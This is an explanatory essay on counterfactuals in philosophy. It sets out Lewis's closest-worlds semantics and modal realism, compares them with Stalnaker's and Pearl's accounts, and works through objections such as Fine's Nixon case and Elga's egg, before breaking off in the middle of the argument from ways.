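# Do counterfactual worlds exist? Lewis's modal realism and Pearl's account of counterfactuals as operations on a mental model

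## What is a counterfactual, and what are possible worlds for?

A counterfactual is a sentence about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, "If colonial powers hadn't invaded, the Americas would be very different" is a counterfactual. So is a blackjack player's complaint that a two would have beaten the dealer. The general form is "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". Philosophers call A the antecedent and C the consequent.

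Counterfactual thinking helps people learn from their mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), people who work out how they could have done better persist longer and improve at similar tasks, while those who dwell on how much worse things could have been do not. Philosophers also use counterfactuals to explain other ideas. On one popular view, "the spark caused the fire" means roughly that there would have been no fire without the spark. A glass is fragile, even if no one ever strikes it, because it would break if someone did.

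But the invasion happened, and nobody struck the glass, so it is hard to see what a true counterfactual describes in the actual world.

A possible world is a complete way things could be. The philosopher David Lewis held that a counterfactual is true when its "then" part holds in the worlds most like ours where its "if" part holds. He also held that these other worlds are as real as ours, a view he called modal realism. The computer scientist Judea Pearl evaluates a counterfactual by altering a model of what causes what and calculating the result, which doesn't require settling whether other worlds exist.

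### How a counterfactual differs from an ordinary "if"

The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent of a counterfactual need not be false. Suppose an archaeologist argues that if people in the Americas had farmed intensively before Columbus, the landscape would have changed in certain ways, and then points out that many river basins show those changes. The archaeologist is using a counterfactual to argue that its antecedent is true. Some writers therefore prefer "subjunctive conditional", but "counterfactual" remains the usual term, and in most cases the antecedent is false.

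What sets these sentences apart is easiest to see in a pair about the killing of President John F. Kennedy in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Most people accept the first sentence, because somebody shot Kennedy, and if it wasn't Lee Harvey Oswald, it was someone else. Few accept the second, because it would be true only if something like a backup gunman had been waiting nearby. The philosopher Ernest Adams introduced the example in 1970 with somewhat different wording, and Lewis's version became the standard one.

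Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, explains the difference by what a listener holds fixed. With the first sentence, the listener keeps Kennedy's death as a known fact, supposes that Oswald is innocent, and concludes that someone else killed Kennedy. With the second, the listener goes back in imagination to before the shooting, supposes that Oswald doesn't fire, and works out what would happen next without assuming that Kennedy dies.

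The two forms also behave differently when the speaker has already denied the antecedent. After saying "Bob never danced," a speaker can add "If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced," but "If Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds like a mistake.

Adams and Lewis concluded that English has two logically distinct kinds of conditional. Rott (2016), in *If Oswald had not killed Kennedy*, finds this unsatisfying because both sentences contain the word "if", and a good theory should explain what they share as well as how they differ. Kulakova and Rinner (2022), in *Oswald revisited*, attribute the difference to emphasis. Listeners take the first sentence to be about who shot Kennedy and the second to be about whether the shooting took place at all. The second sentence also starts to sound true if a speaker makes it about who shot Kennedy ("If Oswald hadn't been the one who shot Kennedy..."). This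 may well be right, and it would mean that "if" has one meaning after all, but we would still need a theory of the ordinary reading of the second sentence, where Kennedy might have lived.

### Why the truth of the parts is not enough

Logicians explain a word like "and" with a truth table. "It is raining and it is cold" is true if both parts are true and false otherwise. The truth of a counterfactual depends on more than the truth of its parts. The singer Janis Joplin died in 1970. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, given what she thought of consumerism, but "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true. The antecedent and consequent are false in both sentences, because Joplin is dead. A truth table gives the same output for the same inputs, so no truth table can make the first sentence false and the second true.

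The material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic, is an especially poor analysis of counterfactuals. It is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, so it would make every counterfactual with a false antecedent true, including "If Joplin were alive, she would be a giraffe."

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who supervised Lewis's doctorate, suspected that in many cases no fact makes a counterfactual true or false. If Julius Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Quine thought the answer depended on the speaker's purpose and imagination, and little on the world. Lewis drew a milder conclusion. The context of a conversation helps to fix which features of Caesar to keep, such as his ruthlessness or his knowledge of weapons, and the counterfactual can then be true or false. All theories of counterfactuals now make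 some room for this kind of context.

Adding information to the antecedent causes a stranger problem. In most reasoning, narrowing a true generalisation is safe: if all the swans in the park are white, then all the sleeping swans in the park are white. Lewis showed how badly this fails for counterfactuals in a 1973 paper that Lewis reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. His example runs roughly as follows:

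- If I had shirked my duty, no harm would have ensued.
- If you and I had both shirked, there would have been harm.
- If we had both shirked and a third person had done much more than duty required, there would have been no harm.

All three can be true together, and the series could go on without end, the verdict reversing each time.

### Goodman's match

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had noticed the same effect in 1947 with a match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true, while the same sentence with "in a room without oxygen" added to the antecedent is false. The shorter sentence evidently relies on facts that the speaker leaves out. We could try to list these facts, such as that the match was dry, there was oxygen and the wind was low. The counterfactual would then be true if the lighting followed from the striking, the listed facts and the laws of nature.

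It is hard to choose which facts belong on the list. It cannot include every fact, because it is also a fact that the match never lit. If we replace the match's dryness with that fact, the laws of nature imply that the match would have been wet if struck. The list should contain only facts that would still have held if I had struck the match. But "would still have held" is itself a counterfactual, so the explanation is circular.

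Another case makes the circle harder to escape. Suppose someone whose job is to prevent fires will strike a match only if it is wet. The match is now dry and there is plenty of oxygen. These facts, the striking and the laws of nature together imply that the match lights. Yet we would naturally judge that if this person had struck the match, it would not have lit. To get that verdict, the list has to include that the match would have been wet if struck, which is another counterfactual.

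Using laws to explain counterfactuals also raises a problem. All gold is malleable, so if that piece of metal were gold, it would be malleable. Every Canadian parent of quintuplets in the first half of the twentieth century was named Dionne, but it does not follow that if Jones had fathered quintuplets there and then, he would have been named Dionne. The first generalisation is a law and the second is an accident. One attractive way to tell them apart is that laws support counterfactuals and accidental generalisations don't. But anyone who distinguishes them this way can't then explain counterfactuals in terms of laws, because the explanation would be circular.

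Lewis thought we could not suppose one fact changed and keep everything else exactly as it was. "Differences never come singly, but in infinite multitudes," he wrote. Suppose that Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, the river he led his army over to start a civil war. Then either his ambitions would have been different or they would have affected him differently, and the orders in his camp and the sound of the oars would also have been different. A theory of counterfactuals must therefore give a principled account of which other facts change.

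### Possible worlds as a device of logic

The tool Lewis brought to this problem came from the study of the words "necessarily" and "possibly". As with "if" in the Joplin sentences, knowing whether the parts of a sentence are true is not always enough to tell whether the whole is true. Suppose "2 + 2 = 4" and "Socrates had a snub nose" are both true. If we put "necessarily" in front of each, the first stays true and the second becomes false.

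The remedy is to ask about more than the actual truth of a sentence. A possible world is a complete way things could be, down to the last detail, and the way things actually are is one of them. In the example, which comes from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "2 + 2 = 4" is true in every world, while "Socrates had a snub nose" is true in some worlds and false in others, depending on his nose there. The rules are then short:

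- "Necessarily A" (in symbols, □A) is true if A is true in every possible world.
- "Possibly A" (◇A) is true if A is true in at least one.

Leibniz had the basic idea in the seventeenth century, and Rudolf Carnap and Saul Kripke turned it into modern logic in the twentieth. Kripke's refinement lets the logician restrict "every" and "at least one" to some range of worlds. For example, if the range contains only worlds that obey our laws of nature, □A means that A is physically necessary.

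Possible worlds let us see why certain inferences fail. Perhaps I will spend the whole evening at home, and perhaps I will spend it at the cinema, but it does not follow that I might do both. There is a world where I do one and a world where I do the other, but no world where I do both. The mistake is the same as concluding that someone in a room is both a child and a pensioner because the room contains some children and some pensioners. In a 1975 reply to the logician Dana Scott, published in *A Companion to David Lewis* (Loewer and Schaffer 2015), Lewis named this as the great advantage of possible worlds. Logicians who did without them could forbid a rule of inference after it had led to a paradox, but could not explain what was wrong with it.

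None of this requires a view about what a world is. In the mathematics, the worlds are just the members of some set, and every sentence is either true or false at each of them. For many purposes, a logician could use numbers as the worlds.

The shirked-duty series rules out treating counterfactuals as strict conditionals over a fixed range of worlds. On that account, "if A had been the case, C would have been" is true when C holds in every world in the range where A holds. Logicians write this as □(A ⊃ C), where ⊃ is the material conditional. Suppose there is no harm in any world in the range where I shirk. These worlds include the ones where you and I both shirk, so there is no harm in those either. But the second sentence in the series requires harm in all of them. Both sentences can be true only if the range contains no worlds where we both shirk. In that case the second sentence is true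 only because there are no such worlds, and "if we had both shirked, the moon would have turned green" is true for the same reason.

Lewis concluded that no single fixed range of worlds works for every counterfactual. His theory lets the range vary with the antecedent, so a more far-fetched antecedent requires considering worlds less like ours.

### Truth, existence and calculation

Three questions run through the debate between Lewis and Pearl, and most of the confusion in it comes from treating them as one:

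- What makes a counterfactual true?
- What are possible worlds: universes like ours, abstract stand-ins, or a convenient fiction?
- How does a mind or a machine work out whether a given counterfactual is true?

Someone can accept an author's view on one of these questions and reject their view on another. Many philosophers use Lewis's theory of truth without believing in his worlds. Lewis was complaining about such philosophers as early as his reply to Scott, which Loewer and Schaffer published. He described colleagues who used possible worlds in their work but called them a metaphor or a useful fiction outside it. Others, he said, spoke only of a set of indices and kept their real opinions to themselves.

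Lewis also did not offer his worlds as a theory of how people think. He told Scott that possible worlds "are not meant to be mental representations". Special cases aside, describing even one world in full would be an infinite task, so nobody could have a whole world in mind. Evidence that people never survey possible worlds when they judge a counterfactual would therefore not contradict Lewis.

Pearl starts with the question about calculation. People know very little about Oswald or about Texas in the 1960s, yet they agree quickly and confidently on the Kennedy sentences. Pearl wants to know what they have in their heads that lets them do this, and what procedure they run on it. A procedure can be a good way to compute counterfactuals without being the way people do it. Pearl calls the psychological evidence mixed, but he claims large successes for his method in the empirical sciences.

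One can therefore accept Lewis's account of when counterfactuals are true and Pearl's account of how to calculate them, and still believe there is only one universe. But Pearl's theory also defines when a counterfactual is true in a given model, so if that definition and Lewis's theory ever imply opposite answers about the same sentence in the same situation, they can't both be right about truth. And anyone who thinks counterfactuals are true because of what happens in other universes needs to explain how we could know what happens there when we are confined to this one.

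## How does Lewis decide whether a counterfactual is true?

Lewis's 1973 book *Counterfactuals* begins with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." Lewis took this to mean, roughly, that kangaroos topple over in any possible state of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as closely as possible. There are also possible worlds where tailless kangaroos walk on crutches, but those worlds differ from ours more than the missing tails require, so they don't affect whether the sentence is true.

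The exact rule is that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when one of these conditions holds:

- Some world where A and C are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and C is false.
- There are no worlds where A is true. The counterfactual is then trivially true, whatever C may be.

"Closer" means more similar to ours overall. Lewis allowed us to leave out worlds too remote ever to matter, though he could think of no convincing case that needed this. No other world is as similar to ours as ours is to itself, so if A is actually true, the closest A-world is our own. The counterfactual is then true if and only if C is true.

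Lewis pictured the worlds as a system of nested spheres. The smallest sphere contains only our world, and each larger one adds worlds less like ours. Apart from the trivial cases, a counterfactual is true if some sphere contains at least one A-world and C is true at every A-world in that sphere. The sentences in the shirked-duty series can therefore all be true together. In the nearest worlds where I shirk, I shirk alone and no harm follows. Worlds where we both shirk lie further out, and harm can follow there without making the first sentence false.

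### Five match worlds

Goodman's match illustrates the rule. Suppose the match is dry, the room is full of air and I never strike it. The table ranks four other worlds by how closely they resemble this one.

| World | What happens there | Does the match light? |
|---|---|---|
| Ours | The match is dry, there is oxygen, and I don't strike it | No |
| World 1 (closest) | I strike the dry match, and there is oxygen | Yes |
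| World 2 | I strike the match after soaking it overnight, and there is oxygen | No |
| World 3 | I strike the dry match in a room without oxygen | No |
| World 4 (furthest) | I strike the dry match in a room without oxygen, and the laws of chemistry let matches burn anyway | Yes |

On Lewis's account, "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true because some world where I strike the match and it lights is closer to the actual world than any world where I strike it and it stays unlit.

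"If I had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. I strike the match in a room without oxygen only in Worlds 3 and 4, and it fails to light in the closer of the two. World 3 was also relevant to the first sentence, because I strike the match there, but it was too far from the actual world to make that sentence false.

The same reasoning explains why counterfactuals don't chain. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, used the example of J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor. In the nearest worlds where Hoover is a communist, he is an American communist, and the worlds where he is born in Russia are further away.

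Lewis thus replaces Goodman's circular list of facts with an ordering of worlds, but the ordering itself needs a basis. World 1 shares with ours the fact that the match is dry, and World 2 shares the fact that it never lights. The table ranks World 1 closer to ours, which assumes without argument that the dryness matters more.

### Stalnaker's single world

Robert Stalnaker had published a similar theory five years before Lewis's book. He first asked how people decide whether to believe a conditional. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested that someone with no opinion about the antecedent should add it hypothetically to their beliefs and then consider whether the consequent is true. Stalnaker extended this to antecedents that people believe to be false, where they must also change their other beliefs as much as consistency requires. To get from belief to truth, he replaced the stock of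 hypothetical beliefs with a possible world.

Stalnaker's rule uses a selection function f(A, w), which takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns one world where A is true. The conditional is true at w if its consequent is true at that world. If A is already true at w, the function returns w itself. If A is impossible, it returns an "absurd world" where everything is true, contradictions included. A further condition keeps the choices for different antecedents consistent with a single ordering of worlds.

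Stalnaker differs from Lewis mainly in always picking exactly one world. C is either true or false there, so for any possible antecedent A, either "if A, would C" or "if A, would not C" is true. This fits how people contradict each other. Stalnaker observed that we deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that if Kennedy were alive today, we would be in it.

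Lewis thought that similarity does not always single out one closest world. The composer Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French, or both Italian? The two possibilities may be equally similar to the actual world, yet Stalnaker's rule makes one answer true. On Lewis's rule both answers are false, although it is true that they would have been either both French or both Italian, and that they *might* both have been French.

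Lewis also doubted that there is always a closest world. Suppose I were over seven feet tall. A world where I am half an inch over is closer to ours than one where I am an inch over, a world where I am a quarter of an inch over is closer still, and so on without end. Lewis's rule still works here because it only compares worlds with each other and doesn't require a closest one. For most everyday examples, though, the two rules give the same result.

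### Nixon and the button

In 1973 Lewis relied on the ordinary idea of overall similarity, the one we use when we compare cities or people. Two years later the philosopher Kit Fine objected with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." Suppose that the missile system works perfectly, so that the sentence is true, and that no holocaust actually happens. Now compare a world where Nixon presses the button and a holocaust follows with one where he presses it and the signal fails. The world with the failed signal is much more like ours, so the sentence is false by Lewis's rule.

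In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis replied that Fine had used the wrong kind of similarity. It could be true both that the world would be very different if Nixon had pressed the button, and that it would not be very different if he had pressed it and the signal had failed. If closeness just meant "not very different", the worlds with the failed signal would be the closest button-pressing worlds, and the first claim would be false. So the similarity that governs counterfactuals can't be the kind we judge offhand. Lewis proposed starting instead from counterfactuals we are sure are true and working out what kind of similarity would make them true.

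He assumed for the purpose that the laws of nature are deterministic, in the sense that two worlds which both obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. A world that shares our past and then departs from it must therefore break our laws somewhere. Lewis called such a breach a miracle. It breaks the laws of our world but not those of the world where it occurs, since a law has no exceptions in its own world. His priorities, from most to least important, are:

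1. Avoid big, widespread and varied miracles.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the two worlds match exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things we care about a great deal.

Lewis compared four kinds of world where Nixon presses the button.

**The war world** is exactly like ours until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a tiny miracle occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in his brain, and he presses it. No more miracles occur, the missiles launch, and a nuclear holocaust follows. Lewis needs this world to count as the closest to ours.

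**The lawful world** has no miracles. Since Nixon presses the button there and not here, determinism implies that it never matches ours exactly, even in the remote past. The war world matches ours exactly until the miracle. Lewis ranks exact match above avoiding small miracles, writing that "a lot of perfect match of particular fact is worth a little miracle," so the war world is closer.

**The failed-signal world** is the one Fine had in mind. It begins like the war world, but a second small miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. Life then goes on much as it does here, but never exactly, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying the image of his finger is on its way into space. Compared with the war world, this world gains only approximate similarity to ours, which counts for little or nothing, and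 it requires an extra small miracle. So the war world is again closer to ours.

In **the cover-up world**, miracles go further and erase every trace. The fingerprints vanish, the wire cools, Nixon's memories change, the click disappears from the tape and the light loses its image. From then on this world matches ours exactly. But each kind of trace needs its own kind of miracle, and together these make up the big, widespread miracle that the first priority rules out.

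The war world ranks closer to the actual world than each of its rivals, so Fine's sentence comes out true. Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, remarks that Lewis rigged the priorities to get this answer. Lewis would hardly have disagreed, since his method was to fit the ranking to known counterfactuals. This means the Nixon case can't count as evidence for the ranking. The evidence has to come from other cases, where the results are mixed.

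The philosopher Pavel Tichý described a man, Jones, who always wears his hat in the rain and wears it at random when it is dry. Today it is raining and Jones has his hat on. "If it hadn't been raining, Jones would have been wearing his hat" seems false. To get that verdict, we must ignore the fact that he is wearing it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" seems true, but only if we keep the later fact that the coin landed heads. Lewis knew of such cases and admitted that he didn't know why they came out differently.

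One plausible explanation is that Jones's hat depends on the weather, while the coin doesn't depend on the bet. If so, closeness between worlds rests on facts about what depends on what. Pearl starts from those facts and explains the Nixon case with a causal model, without ranking miracles.

### Why the past stays fixed

Lewis's larger aim in 1979 was to explain why the future depends on the present but the past doesn't. For example, if he had typed different words today, there would be different words on the page tomorrow, but nobody can say with confidence how yesterday would have been different.

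People do sometimes reason backwards, however. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis called this a backtracking argument. He accepted that it can persuade us briefly, but we soon return to the usual way of thinking, in which the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcomes his pride. Lewis put this down to context, as with Caesar in Korea. The standard reading keeps the past fixed, but a special context can favour the backtracking reading. The phrase "would have to have been" often signals backtracking.

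A simpler theory would hold the past fixed by rule. It would keep actual history until shortly before the time of the antecedent, change as little as possible, and then let our laws take over. Lewis agreed that this works in ordinary cases. He rejected it as a general theory because it can't handle suppositions about no particular time, such as that kangaroos have no tails, and because it rules out time travel and precognition by definition. He thought that whether effects can ever run backwards in time depends on what the universe is like.

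The four priorities don't mention earlier or later. The difference between past and future comes from the worlds we apply them to. One small miracle is enough to make a world depart from ours, but making it rejoin ours exactly takes a huge one. Lewis explained this by the "asymmetry of overdetermination". An event rarely has more than one or two separate sets of earlier conditions that would each have been enough to bring it about. But it leaves a vast number of traces, and he thought that many separate combinations of them would each be enough, given the laws, to guarantee that the event had happened. To rejoin our history, a world must break all the links between these traces and the event.

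Lewis takes this asymmetry to be a fact about universes like ours. In a world containing a single atom, returning to the original course of events would be as easy as departing from it, and the past would depend on the present as much as the future does.

Even in our world, a counterfactual can require a slightly different past. If I struck a match now that is actually a foot from the striking surface, it would have to have started moving a moment ago, unless it crossed the gap instantly. So Lewis allowed a short transition period before the antecedent. But some counterfactuals need a longer one. Pruss reports the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's objection that if Al Gore had been president in November 2001, he would presumably have been president on Inauguration Day that January.

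### Gretta's egg

Lewis ended the paper by regretting that he couldn't connect these asymmetries with the best-known difference between past and future, the growth of entropy (roughly, disorder). The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this connection causes trouble for Lewis, because a small miracle is often enough for a world that has diverged from ours to rejoin our history after all.

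At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. For Lewis, in the closest world where she doesn't crack the egg, a tiny miracle just before 8:00 should make her put it back in the refrigerator. Elga builds a rival world that matches ours exactly from 8:05 onwards and asks how large a miracle it needs.

He starts with the actual state of the world at 8:05 and runs the laws backwards. The egg uncooks, giving its heat back to the pan. Vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on the egg, squeeze it into a round shape and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it. The laws of physics allow this, but it takes extraordinary coordination among the molecules.

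A huge number of microscopic arrangements would look like a cooked egg in a pan. Only a tiny fraction of them lead to uncooking when the laws run backwards, and these are scattered so thinly among the rest that almost any slight change to one of them prevents the uncooking. Elga imagines shifting a few molecules in the pan. They strike their neighbours a little differently, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. Going backwards in time, the egg sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots.

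In this history, run in the normal direction of time, a puddle of rotten slime forms in the pan long before 8:05. It gradually becomes fresher and warmer, and by 8:05 it looks like a newly cooked egg. Then a few molecules shift, which is the only miracle, and everything afterwards matches our world. Gretta never cracked an egg, but she remembers doing it and a neighbour has a videotape of it.

The slime world and the refrigerator world each contain one small miracle, but the slime world matches our whole future exactly and the refrigerator world matches our whole past. Lewis's priorities give no reason to prefer the refrigerator world, so he can't claim that if the egg hadn't been cracked, there would have been no egg in the pan at 8:10. His mistake was to think that traces guarantee the event they seem to record. All the traces of the cracking, together with the laws, are compatible with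 its never having happened. Elga finds that the same is true of shattering glasses, popping balloons and milk mixing into coffee.

Pruss accepts the counterexample but points out that it is a special case, because its antecedent is that something *didn't* happen. This limit seems real, since almost any disturbance will produce a past in which a given event is missing, but only a very particular one would produce a past in which Nixon presses a button. Lewis's answer to Fine may therefore survive. But Elga's counterexample still threatens Lewis's account of causation, which relies on counterfactuals of exactly this form, such as "if the spark hadn't occurred, there would have been no fire."

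Other philosophers have tried to exclude the slime world:

- Dunn adds a criterion to Lewis's ranking that takes account of the laws of the special sciences as well as those of fundamental physics. He counts the Second Law of Thermodynamics, which says that entropy tends to increase, as one of them. The slime world flouts the Second Law on an enormous scale, so it is no longer close.
- Douglas Kutach considers only worlds that begin, as ours did, in a state of low entropy. Pruss replies that this builds the difference between past and future into the definition, when the point was to explain it.
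- Barry Loewer gives up Lewis's ranking for an analysis based on David Albert's work in statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of heat from the motion of particles. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, examines this approach.

Dunn's repair probably keeps the most of Lewis's theory. It gives up the neutrality between past and future in Lewis's ranking, because the Second Law already distinguishes the two. But the Second Law is a fact about our universe, so a universe without it could have a different pattern of dependence, as Lewis wanted.

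Bennett proposed a rule in 1984 that does without miracles. We find the world most like ours at the time of the antecedent, then run our laws forwards and backwards from that moment. Pruss objects with the example of an egg that has smashed on the floor. If the largest piece of shell had been a quarter of an inch further over, the most similar state at that moment would differ only in the position of that piece. But when we run the laws backwards from that state, the pieces don't reassemble into an egg. Bennett's rule therefore implies that if the piece had been a quarter of an inch over, it would never have come from an egg, which is absurd. Lewis's rule avoids this by allowing a small miracle that makes the egg spin differently as it falls.

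Pruss has another case against Lewis that needs no unusual physics. In it, Nixon did press the button, but a thousand independent Soviet devices prevented the launch by cutting the cable. Surely if none of the devices had activated, there would have been a holocaust. But disabling a thousand devices takes a widespread miracle, while a single misfiring neuron could stop Nixon from pressing the button, and then no device would activate and no missile would launch. Lewis's first priority is to avoid widespread miracles, so his account makes this peaceful world the closer one and implies that there would have been no holocaust. A defender could say that the conversation takes Nixon's pressing the button for granted. That may be right, but then context settles part of what the priorities were supposed to settle.

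### What the rule leaves open

None of these arguments depends on what a possible world is. The match example needed a five-row table, a truth value for each sentence in each row, and an order of closeness. Elga's argument needed a second history of the universe, which a physicist could describe as a sequence of particle positions and speeds.

In the 1979 paper, Lewis told readers who preferred ersatz worlds, meaning abstract stand-ins, "to the real thing" that their preference would not matter for his purposes. Pruss also calls the choice irrelevant to the analysis. Lewis's own view appears in one place, where he writes that the person who presses the button is, strictly, "a counterpart of Nixon", someone in another universe who resembles him, rather than Nixon himself. Lewis could have deleted that phrase without changing which counterfactuals come out true, so his reasons for believing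 in other universes have to come from elsewhere.

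## What does modal realism claim, and why did Lewis accept it?

Lewis believed that possible worlds are universes, and he defended this view in his 1986 book *On the Plurality of Worlds*. He held that ours is one of countless universes, and that whatever could have happened here does happen in at least one of them. Some contain talking donkeys, which are as much flesh and blood as the donkeys in ours. In philosophy, "modal" means "concerning possibility and necessity."

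### What a world is

Lewis called two things "worldmates" if every part of one lies at some distance, in space or time, from every part of the other. Julius Caesar is our worldmate because he lived about two thousand years before us, and so is the furthest star. A world is an object whose parts are all worldmates of each other and of nothing outside it. Bricker points out in *David Lewis*, a guide to the 1986 book, that this definition uses only space, time, logic and the relation of part to whole. Much of Lewis's case depends on the fact that the definition doesn't use the word "possible".

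In Lewis's view, other worlds have no spatial relation to ours, so we could not travel to one or see one through a telescope. Nothing in one world causes anything in another either. Lewis explained causation in terms of counterfactuals, and his rule for counterfactuals compares whole worlds, so it gives no meaning to the idea that a change in one world makes a difference inside another.

Philosophers usually call Lewis's worlds "concrete". Lewis hesitated over the word because it has several meanings, but Bricker, in *Concrete Possible Worlds*, finds that the worlds are concrete in all four of the usual senses. They contain things like donkeys, protons and stars. They are individual things, unlike sets or general properties. Their parts are related in space and time and by cause and effect. They are also complete in every detail, like our universe and unlike the plot of a novel.

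### "Actual" works like "here"

If other worlds are the same kind of thing as ours, it isn't obvious what we mean by calling ours the actual one. In *Anselm and Actuality*, Lewis (1970) proposed that "actual" is an indexical, a word like "here", "I" or "now". An indexical keeps the same meaning, but what it refers to depends on who says it, where and when. So anyone who says "the actual world", in our world or another, refers to the world they are in.

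Lewis's main evidence that "actual" is an indexical is that nobody can seriously doubt being actual. If actuality were a special property that only our world had, people in other worlds would have the same evidence for having it as we do and would feel just as sure, so we couldn't know that we weren't the ones who were mistaken. If "actual" is an indexical, this problem disappears, because "I am actual" is like "I am here" and is true whenever anyone says it. "All worlds are actual" is still false wherever anyone says it, just as "all times are present" is false at every time.

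This argument assumes that there are people in other worlds. Someone who already believes in such worlds can use it to decide what to say about actuality, but it gives no one else a reason to believe in them.

"Actual" can also shift in reference within a counterfactual. In "If Max ate less, he would be thinner than he actually is", the word refers to our world. In "If Max ate less, he would actually enjoy himself more", it refers to the world where Max eats less.

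Lewis can also agree with people who say there are no flying pigs. Someone who looks in the fridge and says "there's no beer" isn't denying that other fridges contain beer. Bricker explains that, in the same way, when we say what exists, we normally mean only the things in our own world.

### Counterparts

Worlds don't overlap, so Nixon exists in our world and no other. In *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic*, Lewis (1968) proposed that Nixon may instead have counterparts in other worlds. Your counterpart in another world is someone there who resembles you closely in important respects, and more closely than anything else in that world does. Your counterparts aren't you, but Lewis described them as the people you would have been if the world had been different.

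Without counterparts, Lewis's theory would give absurd results. Lewis took "George W. Bush is necessarily human" to mean that every counterpart of Bush, in any world, is human. If it meant instead that Bush is human in every world he inhabits, he would also be necessarily a former president, because he inhabits only our world.

Because counterparts depend on resemblance, they behave differently from one person who turns up in many worlds:

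- Someone may resemble your counterpart closely without resembling you closely, so a counterpart of your counterpart needn't be yours.
- A person in another world might be a blend of you and your brother, but much more like your brother. That person is your counterpart, but you aren't theirs.
- If a world contains twins who resemble you equally well, you can have two counterparts there. In a world where nothing is much like you, you have none.

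The first of these is useful because it allows a limit to how different you could have been, even though you could have been slightly different and a person like that could have been slightly different again. How much resemblance is enough depends on the conversation, as closeness between worlds does.

### Two translations

"There could have been blue swans" becomes "In some world, there is a blue swan." In symbols, where Ww means that w is a world and Ixw means that x is in w:

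∃w (Ww ∧ ∃x (Ixw ∧ x is a swan ∧ x is blue))

This formula has no symbol for "possibly". It is a claim that certain things exist, like "there is a black swan in Australia", and ordinary logic is enough to reason with it. For example, if something isn't possible, then it is necessarily not so. On Lewis's account, this is the same inference as going from "no world contains a blue swan" to "every world lacks blue swans".

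Lewis uses both counterparts and closeness to evaluate a counterfactual about a named person. Take "If George W. Bush had been a plumber, he would have lived in Texas." There are worlds where a counterpart of Bush is a plumber. The sentence is true if some world where such a plumber lives in Texas is closer to ours than any world where one lives elsewhere. Strictly, the plumber lives in a counterpart of Texas, since Texas, like Bush, exists in only one world.

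### Enough worlds to go round

These translations give the right answers only if there are enough worlds. If blue swans are possible but no world contains one, the first translation turns a true sentence into a false one. Lewis therefore needed a principle to guarantee that every possibility has a world.

Lewis's principle of recombination says that any things can exist together, and that any one of them can exist without the others. Since nothing exists in two worlds, he stated it in terms of duplicates, meaning things exactly alike in themselves. If one world contains a unicorn and another contains a dragon, some world contains a duplicate of the unicorn next to a duplicate of the dragon. The second half of the principle implies that, although a talking head is normally attached to a living body, some world contains a duplicate of the head and no duplicate of the body. Lewis took this half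 from the philosopher David Hume, who denied that there are necessary connections between separate things. Lewis added that the things must fit together in size and shape, because he thought there must be some limit to how big a spacetime can be.

Recombination supplies the worlds that Lewis's theory of counterfactuals relies on. To get a world where Nixon presses the button, we can take a duplicate of our history up to just before the press and join it to a duplicate of part of another world, where a man just like Nixon presses a button. The resulting world may break our laws of nature, but recombination doesn't require worlds to obey them.

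The principle is harder to apply than it looks. To get a flying pig, we would have to rearrange genes or atoms, since sticking wings on a pig isn't enough. Bricker objects that we're confident flying pigs are possible without knowing whether genes or atoms make something a pig. Recombination also can't produce every possibility. Rearranging three-dimensional objects never gives us a world with four dimensions of space, and recombining the fundamental properties found in our world never gives us different ones. Lewis saw that he needed further principles for these cases but didn't formulate them.

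### Not the branches of quantum mechanics

Lewis's worlds differ from those of many-worlds quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. On Everett's view, when a quantum measurement could have several results, all of them occur, each in its own branch of one universe. The branches share a past, obey the same laws and can in principle interfere with one another. Lewis's worlds have no parts in common, so a world that matches ours until Nixon presses the button contains a duplicate of our past, not our past itself. They can also have different laws, and in some of them things travel faster than light. Experiments could count against Everett's branches, because their existence is a question about the physics of our universe. Lewis held that the range of worlds could not have been different, so no experiment bears on it. If Everett was right, Lewis would probably have counted the whole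 branching universe as a single world.

### The argument from ways

Lewis gave his first published argument for other worlds in *Counterfactuals* in 1973. It runs:

1. Things could have been different in countless ways.
2. We can put this another way: there are many ways things could have been.
3. Taken at face value, that sentence says that certain things exist, namely "ways things could have been".
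4. These things are possible worlds.

The method comes from Quine, who held that we are committed to the existence of whatever our accepted statements say there is.

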